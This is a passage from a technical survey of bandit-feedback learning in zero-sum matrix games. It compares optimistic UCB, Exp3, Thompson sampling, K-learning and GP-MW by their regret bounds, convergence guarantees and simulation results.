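An older family of algorithms also has guarantees against any opponent, without needing to observe the opponent's actions. The best known, Exp3, keeps a running total of estimated rewards for each row. When it plays a row, it divides the reward by the probability with which it chose that row, which makes the totals correct on average even for rarely played rows. It then plays each row with a probability that grows exponentially with the row's total, plus a little uniform exploration. O'Donoghue and colleagues quote a bound of order √(nT log n) on its external regret, which is measured against the best row in hindsight. Nash regret is never larger than external regret, so the bound applies to both.

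The number of opponent actions m does not appear in Exp3's bound, whereas the bound for UCB contains √m. Tsallis-INF, a refinement of Exp3, has an explicit bound that makes the comparison concrete. Ito and colleagues state it as 8√(nT) + 2 for rewards between −1 and 1, which is 4√(nT) + 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. Over a million rounds, the guarantees are:

| Game | UCB for matrix games, as printed | Tsallis-INF |
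|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 21,800 | 5,660 |
| 10×10 | 114,800 | 12,650 |
| 10×100 | 375,400 | 12,650 |

For rewards in this range, the corrected constant would raise the values in the UCB column by a further 41%, even with the halved radius. Tsallis-INF, which ignores the game's columns, has the better guarantee at every size, and its guarantee holds for a more demanding measure of regret. The UCB bound contains the factor √m because its proof adds up the regret from learning each entry separately. The Tsallis-INF bound proves that learning a game doesn't inherently require that much regret.

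O'Donoghue and colleagues still prefer the optimistic learner, partly because it lost less than Exp3 in their simulations. They explain that Exp3 cannot quickly drop a row that has no strong role in any plausible equilibrium, whereas an optimistic learner can because it uses the estimates for the whole table at once. If row 3 is clearly worse than row 1 in every column, the optimistic learner stops playing row 3 whatever the opponent does next. They also point out that the variance of Exp3's result can grow like T², so some runs can go badly even though the expected regret is low.

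A worst-case bound describes an algorithm's performance on the hardest game, so ordering algorithms by their bounds may not match their order on typical games. The case for UCB over Exp3 therefore rests on experiments, since the bound doesn't support it. Maiti and colleagues also found a fixed 2×2 game on which UCB's regret grows at least as fast as √T, so the worst case is not limited to contrived matrices that change with T.

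### Weak opponents

O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock with probability 0.2, paper with probability 0.2 and scissors with probability 0.6. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, playing rock every round scores 0.4 on average. Exp3 converges to this strategy, while the optimistic learner converges to the equilibrium strategy of playing each move a third of the time, which scores 0 on average against any opponent.

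On the way there, the learner leans towards rock. The opponent plays scissors most often, so the scissors column has the narrowest intervals and the smallest bonus, which makes it look like the most dangerous column in U. Rock protects against it. This preference weakens as the intervals narrow. After 100,000 rounds, each entry in the scissors column has about 20,000 observations, and each entry in the other columns has about 6,700. Their radii then differ by about 0.04, and the learner plays rock with probability 0.35. It earns about 0.01 a round when it could earn 0.4.

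This restraint makes the learner hard to exploit if the opponent changes. Suppose the opponent above switches to paper after 1,000 rounds. Exp3, still playing mostly rock, now loses about 1 point a round. Rock has a total of about 400 and scissors about 0. Each round of paper lowers rock's total by 1 and raises scissors' total by 1, so Exp3 needs about 200 rounds to move to scissors. By then it has lost 200 of the 400 points it had won, and it is still ahead of the equilibrium player. O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that Exp3's final regret may be no worse. The equilibrium player is the better choice for someone who could not recover from a run of 200 losses, such as a defender whose company would fail.

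Maiti and colleagues note that against a player who never chooses rock, a mixture of one third rock and two thirds scissors does better than the equilibrium. It earns 1/3 against both paper and scissors. The optimistic learner finds this mixture without a special rule. Because the opponent never plays the rock column, its upper bounds stay around 7 and it never constrains the linear program. The learner effectively solves the smaller game in which the opponent can play only paper or scissors.

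The regret bound still holds under this exploitation, although the learner is now vulnerable to rock. If the opponent starts playing rock every round, the learner loses 2/3 of a point per round until the upper bounds in that column fall far enough to influence its strategy. This takes roughly a hundred rounds with a horizon of 100,000. So whether the optimistic learner exploits an opponent depends on which columns the opponent never plays. The learner gains almost nothing if the opponent only plays some columns more often than others.

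### Low regret is not convergence

Low Nash regret does not bound the Nash gap. Against the opponent who never plays rock, the learner earns 1/3 more per round than the value of the game. But the opponent could gain a full point per round by switching to rock, so the Nash gap of their strategies stays at 1 or more until the opponent notices.

Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games …*, distinguish several kinds of convergence for two players who both learn. They measure the distance from equilibrium by the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. Average-iterate convergence means that this sum goes to zero for the players' average strategies. Random-iterate convergence means that the sum, averaged over all rounds so far, goes to zero, which allows occasional bad rounds. Last-iterate convergence means that the sum goes to zero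 for the strategies the players use in round t as t grows, which rules out bad rounds late in the game. Regret bounds usually give only average-iterate convergence, as *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) notes, and the regret must be external regret. Some optimistic self-play algorithms achieve random-iterate convergence.

The usual form of optimism cannot achieve the third at a good rate, even with no opponent. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider the common UCB rule whose bonus is √(log(2t²/δ)/count). The logarithm grows with the round number t, so the bonus of an unplayed machine slowly rises until the learner tries it again. With the earlier two slot machines, which pay out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, δ = 0.05 and estimates equal to the true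 averages, the learner plays the worse machine about 70 more times between round 100,000 and round 1,000,000. This hardly affects regret, but in a clinical trial, a patient who receives the worse treatment in round 900,000 gets no benefit from the good average.

Removing the growing logarithm doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues analyse lil'UCB, whose bonus for a machine depends only on how many times that machine has been played, on two machines with noiseless payouts. They prove that it still makes late choices with a shortfall of order at least t^(−1/4), whereas algorithms that permanently eliminate bad machines keep the shortfall to order t^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.01 in round 10,000.

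Elimination is hard to carry over to games. A learner finds out how good a slot machine is by playing it, but to find out whether a pair of actions is an equilibrium, the players must play other pairs to learn the payoffs of deviating. Hait and colleagues construct a 3×3 game in which one pair is very close to equilibrium, but measuring how close requires playing pairs from which the players could gain more than 1 by deviating. Players who eliminated those bad pairs early could not make that measurement.

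Their own method divides time into epochs that double in length and uses no upper confidence bounds. At the start of each epoch, both players estimate the payoff matrix from the previous epoch's data alone and solve the estimated game with an extra penalty on each player. The penalty adds up a multiple of log(1/x) for each action, where x is the probability of playing it, so it grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. Each player therefore keeps trying every action, but tries the bad ones rarely. The weight of the penalty shrinks from epoch to epoch. For games with d actions per player, Hait and colleagues prove that with high probability the sum of possible gains is of order d²/√t in every round, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that both players run the algorithm, so it gives no guarantee against an arbitrary opponent.

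The players also need to see each other's actions. When they see only their own rewards, the best possible rate with high probability is t^(−1/4). Hait and colleagues tested their method on two simulated security games, with 61×21 and 39×35 actions, for ten million rounds. It came closer to equilibrium than four algorithms that ignore the opponent's actions and one simple algorithm that uses them.

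*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves the rate to √(d/t), which no algorithm can beat by more than logarithmic factors. With ten actions per player, this cuts the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. This algorithm doesn't build a payoff matrix or confidence intervals either. Each player runs an algorithm related to Exp3 in the background and plays a running average of the strategies that algorithm produces, weighted so that the average stays close to the last strategy known to be good.

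The constants are far from practical. In a game with three actions per player, with 95% confidence and the parameters Zhang sets for the proof, the algorithm's first phase lasts at least 8.7 million rounds. This phase is meant to lower the guaranteed sum of possible gains from 2, the maximum, to 1.

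## Other ways to act on the same uncertainty

The best-case rule acts on the most favourable game in the confidence set. A learner with the same data could instead draw a game from the set at random, or average over the whole set. It could also use optimistic payoffs only to judge how each of its rows would have done against the opponent's last move, without choosing a game.

### Playing a randomly drawn game

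Thompson sampling needs a prior, a probability distribution over payoff matrices that describes the learner's expectations before it has data. As rewards arrive, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. In each round it draws one matrix from the posterior, computes an optimal mixed strategy for that matrix, and plays it.

With slot machines this works very well. Nobody has to choose a confidence radius, because the posterior determines how often the learner tries an uncertain machine. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that any valid sequence of confidence sets gives a bound on the sampler's average regret, so the sampler gets the benefit of the best sequence without anyone having to find it. One might expect the same in games, but they found a 2×2 game in which sampling fails:

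| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | r | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

The learner knows every entry except r, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability under the prior. In fact r = 1, so row 1 is at least as good as row 2 in both columns, the opponent's best reply is column 2, and the value of the game is 0.

If r were −1, the learner's optimal strategy would be to play each row half the time, for a value of −1/2. The sampler draws r = −1 in half of the rounds and then plays row 2 with probability 1/2, so it plays row 2 in a quarter of all rounds. An opponent who knows that r = 1 always plays column 2, so the sampler loses 1 each time it plays row 2. Its average loss is 1/4 per round, or 250 over 1,000 rounds. Since the opponent never plays column 1, the sampler never sees r, its posterior never changes, and the losses continue forever.

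The best-case learner sets r = 1 and always plays row 1. It never finds out what r is either, but it loses nothing.

Suppose r is −1, so the best-case learner is wrong. To profit from the mistake, the opponent would have to play column 1, where the learner would earn −1 instead of the value −1/2. The learner would then see r and switch to the right mixture. An opponent can only exploit an optimistic error by playing the column that reveals it, but it can exploit a pessimistic error by playing a different column, where the learner sees nothing new.

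### Why sampling needs an ignorant opponent

The slot-machine version of this problem has a machine X that always pays 0 and a machine Y that always pays r. The sampler still draws r = −1 half the time, and then it plays X and misses a reward of 1. Otherwise it plays Y, sees r, and never errs again. On average it wastes one round. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite the general result behind this example, which is that a sampler with no opponent can lose a lot in a round only if it is also learning about the best action. In the game, whether the learner sees r also depends on the opponent's move.

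The size of the damage depends on what the opponent knows. The table gives the sampler's Nash regret per round for as long as r stays hidden:

| Opponent | If r = 1 | If r = −1 | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays column 2 whatever r is | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Knows r and plays the equilibrium | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

The first opponent does not know r, so always playing column 2 helps the learner as often as it hurts. If r = −1, the value is −1/2, but the sampler earns −1/4 against column 2. Bayesian regret averages over the prior, so the sampler has zero Bayesian regret against this opponent. The second opponent plays column 2 only when that hurts the learner and otherwise mixes equally between the columns, so gains no longer offset the losses.

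The standard argument for sampling relies on the true game and the sampled game having the same distribution, given the data. These distributions no longer match when the opponent is informed. If r were −1, the second opponent would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of playing column 2 twenty times in a row, so twenty such rounds are strong evidence that r = 1. The sampler ignores this evidence because it updates only on rewards. It could use the evidence by assuming that the opponent knows the game and plays the equilibrium, but that assumption would be wrong for the first opponent.

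Sampling does have guarantees when the opponent has no private knowledge. In *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021) prove a bound on Bayesian regret that grows with √T. It covers games that move between states and holds against any opponent whose strategy depends on the history of play. In *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for games that restart after a fixed number of rounds, both for self-play and against an opponent that runs an arbitrary learning algorithm. With one state and one round per episode, the second bound becomes √(nmT log(nmT)) up to a constant, the same order as the bound for UCB.

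Learning is easier still in self-play. In *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026), a single sampled matrix determines both players' strategies, and the noise is Gaussian. In the 2×2 game above, half of the samples would have r = −1. With those samples, both players would mix equally and reach the entry r a quarter of the time, so they would first see it after eight rounds on average. Abe and colleagues prove that in every fixed game with a unique equilibrium, the players' possible gains from deviating, summed over T rounds, grow no faster than √T in expectation. If the players don't need to randomize in equilibrium, the sum grows only like log T. They also find the exact coefficient of the √T term, which depends on the equilibrium strategies and the noise level.

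### K-learning

K-learning also keeps a posterior, but it doesn't draw from it. O'Donoghue introduced it in 2018 for a single decision maker, and O'Donoghue and colleagues adapted it to matrix games. It gives each row an optimistic score that takes all plausible payoffs into account. If aᵢ is the list of payoffs in row i and q is a mixed strategy of the opponent, the score is

Gᵢ = τ log E[exp(aᵢ·q / τ)],

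where aᵢ·q is the row's expected payoff against q, the expectation E is over the posterior, and τ is a positive number called the temperature.

The exponential makes the score optimistic. Take the unknown r again, with r/τ equal to 1 or −1. The average of e¹ and e⁻¹ is 1.54, which is higher than e⁰ = 1, so an uncertain payoff with mean 0 scores above a certain payoff of 0. If the posterior of every entry is an independent normal distribution with mean μᵢⱼ and variance s²ᵢⱼ, the score has a simple form:

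Gᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼμᵢⱼ + Σⱼ qⱼ²s²ᵢⱼ / (2τ).

The first sum is the row's expected payoff, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. In each round the learner does the following:

1. It finds the q and τ that minimise τ log Σᵢ exp(Gᵢ/τ). This expression is a smooth version of the highest score, so q is the opponent's strongest reply to the optimistic scores.
2. It plays each row with a probability proportional to exp(Gᵢ/τ).

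A low temperature concentrates play on the best row but raises the bonus, and a high temperature does the reverse. The minimisation balances these effects, so there is no confidence radius to tune. The problem is convex and standard software can solve it, although it is harder than the linear program that UCB solves.

In the 2×2 game, the expression in step 1 is τ log(cosh(q₁/τ) + exp(−q₂/τ)), where cosh(x) is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. Since cosh is never below 1, the expression is always positive, and it approaches its lower bound of 0 when q₁ = 0 and τ shrinks to zero. The learner plays row 1 with certainty in this limit. Like UCB, K-learning never learns r and loses nothing as a result. It usually plays a mixed strategy, but the data determine its probabilities, so it is never pessimistic by chance.

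O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that

Bayesian regret ≤ 2√(nmT · log n · (1 + log T)).

For a 10×10 game over a million rounds, this is about 116,800, close to the 114,800 that their printed bound gives for UCB. They present the K-learning bound as valid against any opponent, but the proof assumes that the opponent's strategy depends only on the history, which excludes an opponent who knows the matrix and plays a best response. The theorem therefore covers roughly the same opponents as the bounds for Thompson sampling, and the evidence that K-learning withstands an informed opponent comes from the 2×2 game and from simulations.

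### Optimistic payoffs for a no-regret learner

Hedge needs to know after each round what every row would have earned, but bandit feedback gives the learner the reward of only one row. GP-MW, the algorithm of Sessa and colleagues, fills in the missing rewards with upper confidence bounds:

1. The learner draws a row from its current probabilities, then sees the opponent's column and a noisy reward.
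2. For every row, it looks up the upper bound of the payoff in that column and caps it at 1, the highest possible reward.
3. It multiplies the probability of each row by exp(−η(1 − bound)) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With n rows, the step size η is √(8 log n / T).

Suppose the defender of the two servers gives each row a probability of 0.5, the intruder attacks the web server, and the upper bounds in that column are 0.4 for monitoring mail and 1 for monitoring the web server. In a game of 1,000 nights, η is 0.074, so the probability of monitoring mail falls only to 0.489, but such small changes add up over hundreds of nights.

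The learner needs upper bounds only for the columns the opponent plays, because it never solves a game or looks for the column that would hurt it most. In the game with the unknown r, it would see column 2 every time, find that row 2 earns −1 there, and shift to row 1 without needing to know r.

Sessa and colleagues measure performance by external regret, and their proof splits it in two. Hedge keeps the shortfall small when the upper bounds serve as rewards, by about √(T log n). The rest is the amount by which the upper bounds overstate the payoffs of the pairs that occurred, as in the proof for UCB. Together they give a regret of order

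√(T log n) + γ√T,

where γ is the same information term that widens their confidence bounds. If γ is small, which requires smooth payoffs, the number of rows matters only through its logarithm, almost as if the learner saw every reward, whereas Exp3's bound contains √n.

*Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* turns this design into a general recipe, called Optimism-then-NoRegret. Any method of producing optimistic rewards can feed any learner built for full information. Besides Hedge, the paper uses regret matching, which adds up how much better each row would have done than the learner did, and plays rows in proportion to these totals, ignoring negative ones. The regret in a round then has three parts:

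- the no-regret learner's shortfall when it takes the imagined rewards as real
- the amount by which the imagined reward of the best row falls below its true payoff
- the amount by which the imagined reward of the row played exceeds its true payoff

Plain Thompson sampling fails at the second part. The proof requires an imagined reward to fall below the true payoff with probability at most order 1/√T, but a single draw from a bell curve around the estimate falls below that payoff about half the time.

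The paper shows the failure in a game whose entries are 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, with a learner that uses regret matching and an opponent who always plays a best response. After one round, the learner puts all its probability on one row, say row 2. The opponent replies with column 1, and the learner earns 0.9. The learner has no data on row 1 in this column, so it draws that reward from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Row 1's total regret therefore falls by about 0.9 a round on average, while its random variation grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. As play continues, the learner becomes less likely to try row 1, which would have earned 1.

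The learner can therefore get stuck forever, earning 0.1 less per round than the best row would and 0.05 less than the value of the game. With a noise variance of 0.1 in the learner's model, the paper's calculation implies at least a 54% chance that the learner never leaves the first row it settles on. The example depends on a prior that underestimates the payoffs and on a learner that assumes the payoffs are noisy when they are not. The paper only conjectures that the failure persists with a correct prior.

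Optimistic Thompson sampling fixes this by drawing several samples for each payoff and keeping the highest. A single draw for row 1 exceeds 0.9 in 18% of rounds, but the highest of thirty draws exceeds 1 in 99% of rounds, so row 1's total soon starts to rise.

The guarantee needs far more draws than that. For 50 rows after ten million rounds, the formula in the proof requires about 16 million draws per payoff. The highest of that many draws is more than five standard deviations above the mean, which is more optimistic than the upper confidence bound in the same proof. In the paper's tests, performance barely changed between 10, 20 and 30 draws, and the highest of 30 draws is about two standard deviations above the mean. So the version that did well in these tests is much less optimistic than the one with the guarantee.

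### What the number of action pairs costs

The advantage of these methods over Exp3 depends on payoffs that follow a pattern. In a game whose nm payoffs are unrelated, γ grows in proportion to nm, up to a logarithm, because the learner has to learn each payoff separately. Ignoring logarithms, the bounds for such a game are:

| Learner | Regret measure | Growth | Opponents the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
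| UCB for matrix games | Nash | √(nmT) | Any |
| K-learning | Nash, averaged over a prior | √(nmT) | No private knowledge of payoffs |
| Exp3 | External | √(nT) | Any |
| GP-MW | External | nm√T | Any |
| Optimistic Thompson sampling with Hedge | External, averaged over a prior | √(nmT) | No private knowledge of payoffs |

The bound in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* improves on GP-MW's because it averages over a prior. But it assumes that the opponent's moves carry no information about the payoffs beyond what is in the history, a condition that also limits the theorem for K-learning. GP-MW's proof works for a fixed payoff function and allows an adaptive, hostile opponent.

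Of all these methods, Exp3 has the regret that grows most slowly with the number of actions. The paper tested this in self-play games with n actions per player, for n from 2 to 100 and ten million rounds. Theory predicts that doubling n doubles the average regret for optimistic Thompson sampling and raises it by 41% for Exp3, and the measured slopes matched almost exactly. The optimistic methods did better than Exp3 at the sizes shown, but their lead shrank as the games grew. In a large enough game without structure, Exp3 should do better.

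### Rock-paper-scissors in simulation

O'Donoghue and colleagues compared UCB, K-learning, Thompson sampling and Exp3 on rock-paper-scissors with noisy rewards, averaging 100 runs of 1,000 rounds each. They added up the absolute difference between the value of the game and the expected reward, because wins and losses would otherwise cancel in self-play.

In self-play, UCB and K-learning approached the equilibrium quickly, and Thompson sampling did well too. Exp3 did not approach it. Its two copies circled the equilibrium, each winning for a while and then losing, so the sum grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

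They then replaced the second player with a best responder who knows the matrix and the learner's mixed strategy in every round. Thompson sampling lost heavily to this opponent, so its weakness isn't confined to the specially built 2×2 game. Exp3 slowly converged to the equilibrium, since any other strategy loses to such an opponent. In direct matches, UCB and K-learning beat Exp3 easily. They were about even against each other, though UCB did slightly better.

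### A random game with ten rows and five columns

The second experiment used a random 10×5 game with payoffs drawn from a bell curve around 0.5, wide enough that many were negative. The learner played 1,000 rounds, again in 100 runs. In one version, "nature" chose the columns without regard to the learner, using a mixed strategy that changed at random every 50 rounds. In the other, a best responder chose them. O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested two naive learners that ignored the columns and treated the ten rows as slot machines.

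| Learner | Mean reward, nature | Negative rewards, nature | Mean reward, best responder | Negative rewards, best responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.7% | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| UCB for matrix games | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.787 | 2.3% | 0.027 | 37.4% |
| Naive Thompson sampling | 1.159 | 15.9% | −1.703 | 100% |
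| Naive UCB | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100% |

Against nature, the naive UCB learner earned the most. Nature doesn't react to the learner, so a row that has done well on average is a reasonable choice, and preparing for the worst column loses reward. Against the best responder, the same learner received a negative reward in every round because it puts all its probability on one row at a time, and the opponent picks the worst column for that row.

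K-learning's reward per round is 0.334 lower than naive UCB's against nature and 2.131 higher against the best responder. So K-learning has the higher expected reward if the chance of facing a best responder is above about 14%. A defender against intruders should probably assume a higher chance than that, while a driver choosing a route around road works may not need to.

K-learning also did better than UCB against the best responder, although their bounds are similar. UCB's wide intervals are a likely reason. If 1,000 rounds were spread evenly over 50 entries, each entry would have 20 observations and UCB's radius for it would be 1.36, which is large compared with most differences between payoffs. By comparison, if the noise has standard deviation 1, a posterior after 20 observations has a standard deviation of about 0.22.

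The payoffs in this experiment also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that the proofs for UCB and K-learning assume. O'Donoghue and colleagues call their experiments far from definitive, and results from a 10×5 game over 1,000 rounds don't establish which learner is best in larger or longer games.

### Roads, radar and film recommendations

Sessa and colleagues tested no-regret learners on a larger problem, a simulation of the Sioux Falls road network with 24 junctions, 76 road segments and 528 players, each choosing among up to five routes. In one test, 100 players learned for 100 rounds while the rest always took the shortest route. The learners had lower regret and caused less congestion with GP-MW than with Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3, or Q-BRI, an algorithm that sees the same data as GP-MW and provably converges to an equilibrium in this type of game. As more players learned, congestion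 fell with GP-MW but not with the other two.

Their film experiment shows why the learner needs to randomize. A system recommends one of 1,682 films without knowing which of 943 users will see it, and an adversary picks the user. GP-UCB chooses a film as if the most favourable user for it will see it, so it is optimistic about the other player, like teammates who expect cooperation. StableOpt picks the film whose upper bound is highest for its least favourable user, which is the best-case rule without mixed strategies. The average regret of both stayed constant, even when the users came at random, while GP-MW's fell towards zero. GP-UCB and StableOpt choose films deterministically from the data, so an adaptive adversary can predict their choices.

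*Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* repeats the road experiment and adds a radar that tries to avoid a jammer. The radar has 27 patterns of three frequencies, and the jammer picks a frequency in proportion to how often the radar used it in its last ten pulses. The table shows how many samples each learner needed to reach a fixed level of average regret, calculated from the paper's percentages with GP-MW set to 100:

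| Learner | Radar | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 838 | 204 |
| GP-MW (upper bounds with Hedge) | 100 | 100 |
| Upper bounds with regret matching | 66 | 22 |
| Optimistic Thompson sampling with Hedge | 31 | 75 |
| Optimistic Thompson sampling with regret matching | 16 | 16 |

On the roads, most of the improvement over GP-MW comes from replacing Hedge with regret matching, and the way of being optimistic matters less. On the radar problem, the way of being optimistic matters more. Regret matching's success is theoretically surprising, since its bound contains √n where Hedge's contains √(log n).

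The paper also includes a 10×5 test against a changing opponent, with the same design as O'Donoghue and colleagues' test. Exp3 averaged a reward of 1.24 and had negative rewards 19.4% of the time. Optimistic Thompson sampling with Hedge averaged 1.55 and had negative rewards 2.5% of the time, so a learner can try to exploit its opponent without being fragile. The paper includes no runs of UCB for matrix games or K-learning. Because the two experiments used separately drawn payoffs, comparing their results can't establish whether the new learner would also beat the best-case rule.

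## Why the best-case rule is slow on easy games, and what is faster

On a fixed problem, slot-machine learners lose far less than the √T bound for UCB for matrix games suggests. For the earlier pair of machines, the bound of Auer and colleagues rises only from about 308 after 100,000 plays to about 370 after a million. Regret that grew like √T would more than triple over the same range.

A √T regret bound holds for all payoffs at once, including those that get harder as T grows, such as two machines whose averages differ by 1/√T. An instance-dependent bound describes how regret grows with T when the payoffs stay fixed. Its constants depend on the problem, for example on the gap between the machines, but once the learner has seen enough to tell them apart, further rounds add almost no regret.

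O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured that no logarithmic bound of this kind holds in matrix games against all opponents, though one might hold in self-play. They were right about their own algorithm, but other learners can come close to a logarithmic bound, with Nash regret of order log² T on every fixed game.

### A fixed game that costs UCB √(T log T)

Maiti and colleagues prove the lower bound for UCB on this game:

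| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1/3 |

If the learner plays row 1 with probability p, it earns 2p/3 against column 1 and (1 − p)/3 against column 2. These are equal at p = 1/3, so the value is 2/9. In equilibrium the opponent also plays column 1 a third of the time. The rewards have no noise, so every average is exact after one observation, but the learner doesn't know this and keeps adding the usual confidence radius.

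For the first half of the game, the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy. Both rows then earn 2/9 on average, so the learner loses nothing, but it sees some pairs more often than others. If the learner also plays close to its equilibrium, the four pairs occur in about 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9 of the rounds. Let δ be the radius of an entry that occurs in every round. Since a radius shrinks with the square root of the count, the radii are 3δ and 2.12δ in the first row and 2.12δ and 1.5δ in the second. Solving the matrix of upper bounds gives

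p = (1/3 + 1.5δ − 2.12δ) / (1 + 3δ − 2.12δ − 2.12δ + 1.5δ) ≈ 1/3 − 0.71δ.

This is the same bias as in rock-paper-scissors. The opponent has played column 2 twice as often as column 1, so the learner leans towards row 2, which protects against column 2.

In the second half, the opponent plays column 1, and the learner loses 2/3 of its error in every round. With T = 100,000, δ is 0.032 at half-time and the learner plays row 1 with probability 0.311. The bias disappears only when both columns have occurred equally often. Ignoring chance variation, the correction goes like this:

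| Rounds since the opponent switched | Probability of row 1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.311 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.313 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 0.320 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 0.327 | 90 |
| 16,700 | 0.333 | 103 |

UCB changes its strategy only as its confidence radii change, and after N observations, one more observation shrinks a radius by order N^(−3/2). The error UCB must correct is of order √(log T / T), so correcting it takes a constant fraction of the T rounds, and the losses over those rounds add up to order √(T log T).

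In the first phase of the formal proof, the opponent steers the learner by playing the equilibrium only while p lies between 0.33 and 0.34, and otherwise playing the column that hurts the learner. If the learner spends more than √(T log T) rounds outside this band, it loses at least 0.002 in each of them, which is enough to prove the result. Otherwise, the second phase begins with counts close to those above. The proof then counts the losses from only T/1000 rounds, which total less than 1 for T = 100,000. It therefore shows how the loss grows but gives little information about its size. Even the estimate of 103 is only about 0.5% of what the equilibrium strategy would earn over the whole game.

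### Learners that ignore the opponent's action

Hedge has the same weakness for a different reason. In the server game introduced at the start, the defender should monitor mail with probability 2/3. If the intruder attacks each server half the time, both rows detect half of the attacks. Hedge weights the rows only by their past results, so on average it plays them equally.

Now suppose the intruder attacks mail with probability 1/2 + 1/(100√T). A defender who still plays the rows equally loses 1/(400√T) per night, or √T/400 in total. T nights of noisy results are too few for the defender to detect such a small shift. A larger shift would increase the defender's nightly loss, but Hedge would detect it and monitor mail more often. Maiti and colleagues make this argument precise and extend it to every learner that updates only on the rewards of the rows, even if it sees the reward every row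 would have earned.

Playing the equilibrium of the estimated matrix fails too, even when the learner sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix after every round. In the game with payoffs 2/3 and 1/3, suppose the learner's p misses 1/3 by 0.5/√t in round t. An opponent who knows the true matrix can exploit this error by playing column 1 when p is too low and column 2 when it is too high. The learner then loses at least a third of its error each round. The total loss is at least about 333 over a million rounds and grows like √T.

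But the opponent's choices reveal the error. An opponent who keeps playing column 1 either knows that p is too low or is giving the learner extra reward. Maiti and colleagues prove that any learner that ignores these choices loses order √T on some fixed-size games whose payoffs differ by only about 1/√T, no matter how it uses the matrix data.

### Correcting in small steps

A learner can use this information by moving p slightly after each opponent action. Let s = p − 1/3 be its error. Against column 1 it earns 2s/3 more than the value, and against column 2 it earns s/3 less. Suppose it raises p by 2η/3 after column 1 and lowers it by η/3 after column 2, where η is a small step size. The loss in each round is then −s × (change in s) / η. Because the square of the new error is s² + 2s × (change in s) + (change in s)², the loss can also be written as

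(s² − s²ₙₑₓₜ) / (2η) + (change in s)² / (2η).

When we sum over the rounds, the first part cancels except for the first and last errors. The total loss is at most the square of the first error divided by 2η, plus a term of order ηT. The opponent can gain from an error only by playing the column that shrinks it. To create a new error, the opponent must play the column that gives the learner more than the value of the game.

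The right step size depends on the starting error. A learner that knows nothing starts with a large error, so with steps of order 1/T it would keep losing for most of the game. Hedge uses steps of order 1/√T, which make both terms order √T. A learner that first estimates the equilibrium to within about √(log T / T) can use steps of order 1/T, and its total loss is then of order log T.

Suppose such a learner starts with the same half-time error as UCB, faces the same opponent and uses η = 1/T. The formula limits its loss to log(8T²) + 1/9:

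| Rounds in the game | Approximate loss of UCB | Limit for the small-step learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 103 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 355 | 30 |
| 100,000,000 | 4,060 | 39 |

The small-step learner doesn't need to know the equilibrium exactly, but it has to estimate the differences between the rows' payoffs in each column. An error in these estimates adds at most the error times s to the regret in each round. The error and s are both of order √(log T / T), so this adds only order log T to the regret over T rounds.

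Maiti and colleagues turn this idea into a learner for games of any size, provided it sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix each round. It first plays the equilibrium of the estimated matrix until it has identified the rows and columns that the true equilibrium uses. Then it freezes its estimates, limits its strategy to a small box around the estimated equilibrium, and moves within the box after every opponent action. If it reaches the edge, it stays there, and opponent actions that would push it further in the same direction give it more than the value of the game. It refreshes the estimates each time the number of rounds doubles. Each refresh adds order log T to the Nash regret, and there are at most about log T refreshes, so the total is of order log² T.

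With bandit feedback, the learner must also collect the data without losing much reward. Maiti and colleagues solved this for 2×2 games by choosing strategies for which every opponent action either adds useful data or gives the learner at least the value. Suppose the learner has found that row 1 is better than row 2 in column 1. The entry for row 1 and column 1 is then at least the value, as 0.75 is in the server game. The learner can keep playing row 1, getting at least the value each round, until the opponent picks column 2, and only then use a round to explore.

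Their regret bound is of order log T / Δ³ + log² T / Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column. Halving Δ multiplies the first term by eight and the second by four. In simulations on the game with payoffs 2/3 and 1/3, with up to 100 million rounds and three different opponents, the learner beat both UCB and Exp3 once the horizon was long enough. The regret of both UCB and Exp3 approached √T growth.

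### Settling for a single row

Ito and colleagues (2026) get logarithmic regret against their weaker benchmark, the pure-strategy maximin value, which is the most a player can guarantee without randomizing. Their algorithm, Maximin-UCB, differs from UCB for matrix games mainly in the last step, where it plays the single row whose lowest upper bound is highest instead of mixing over rows.

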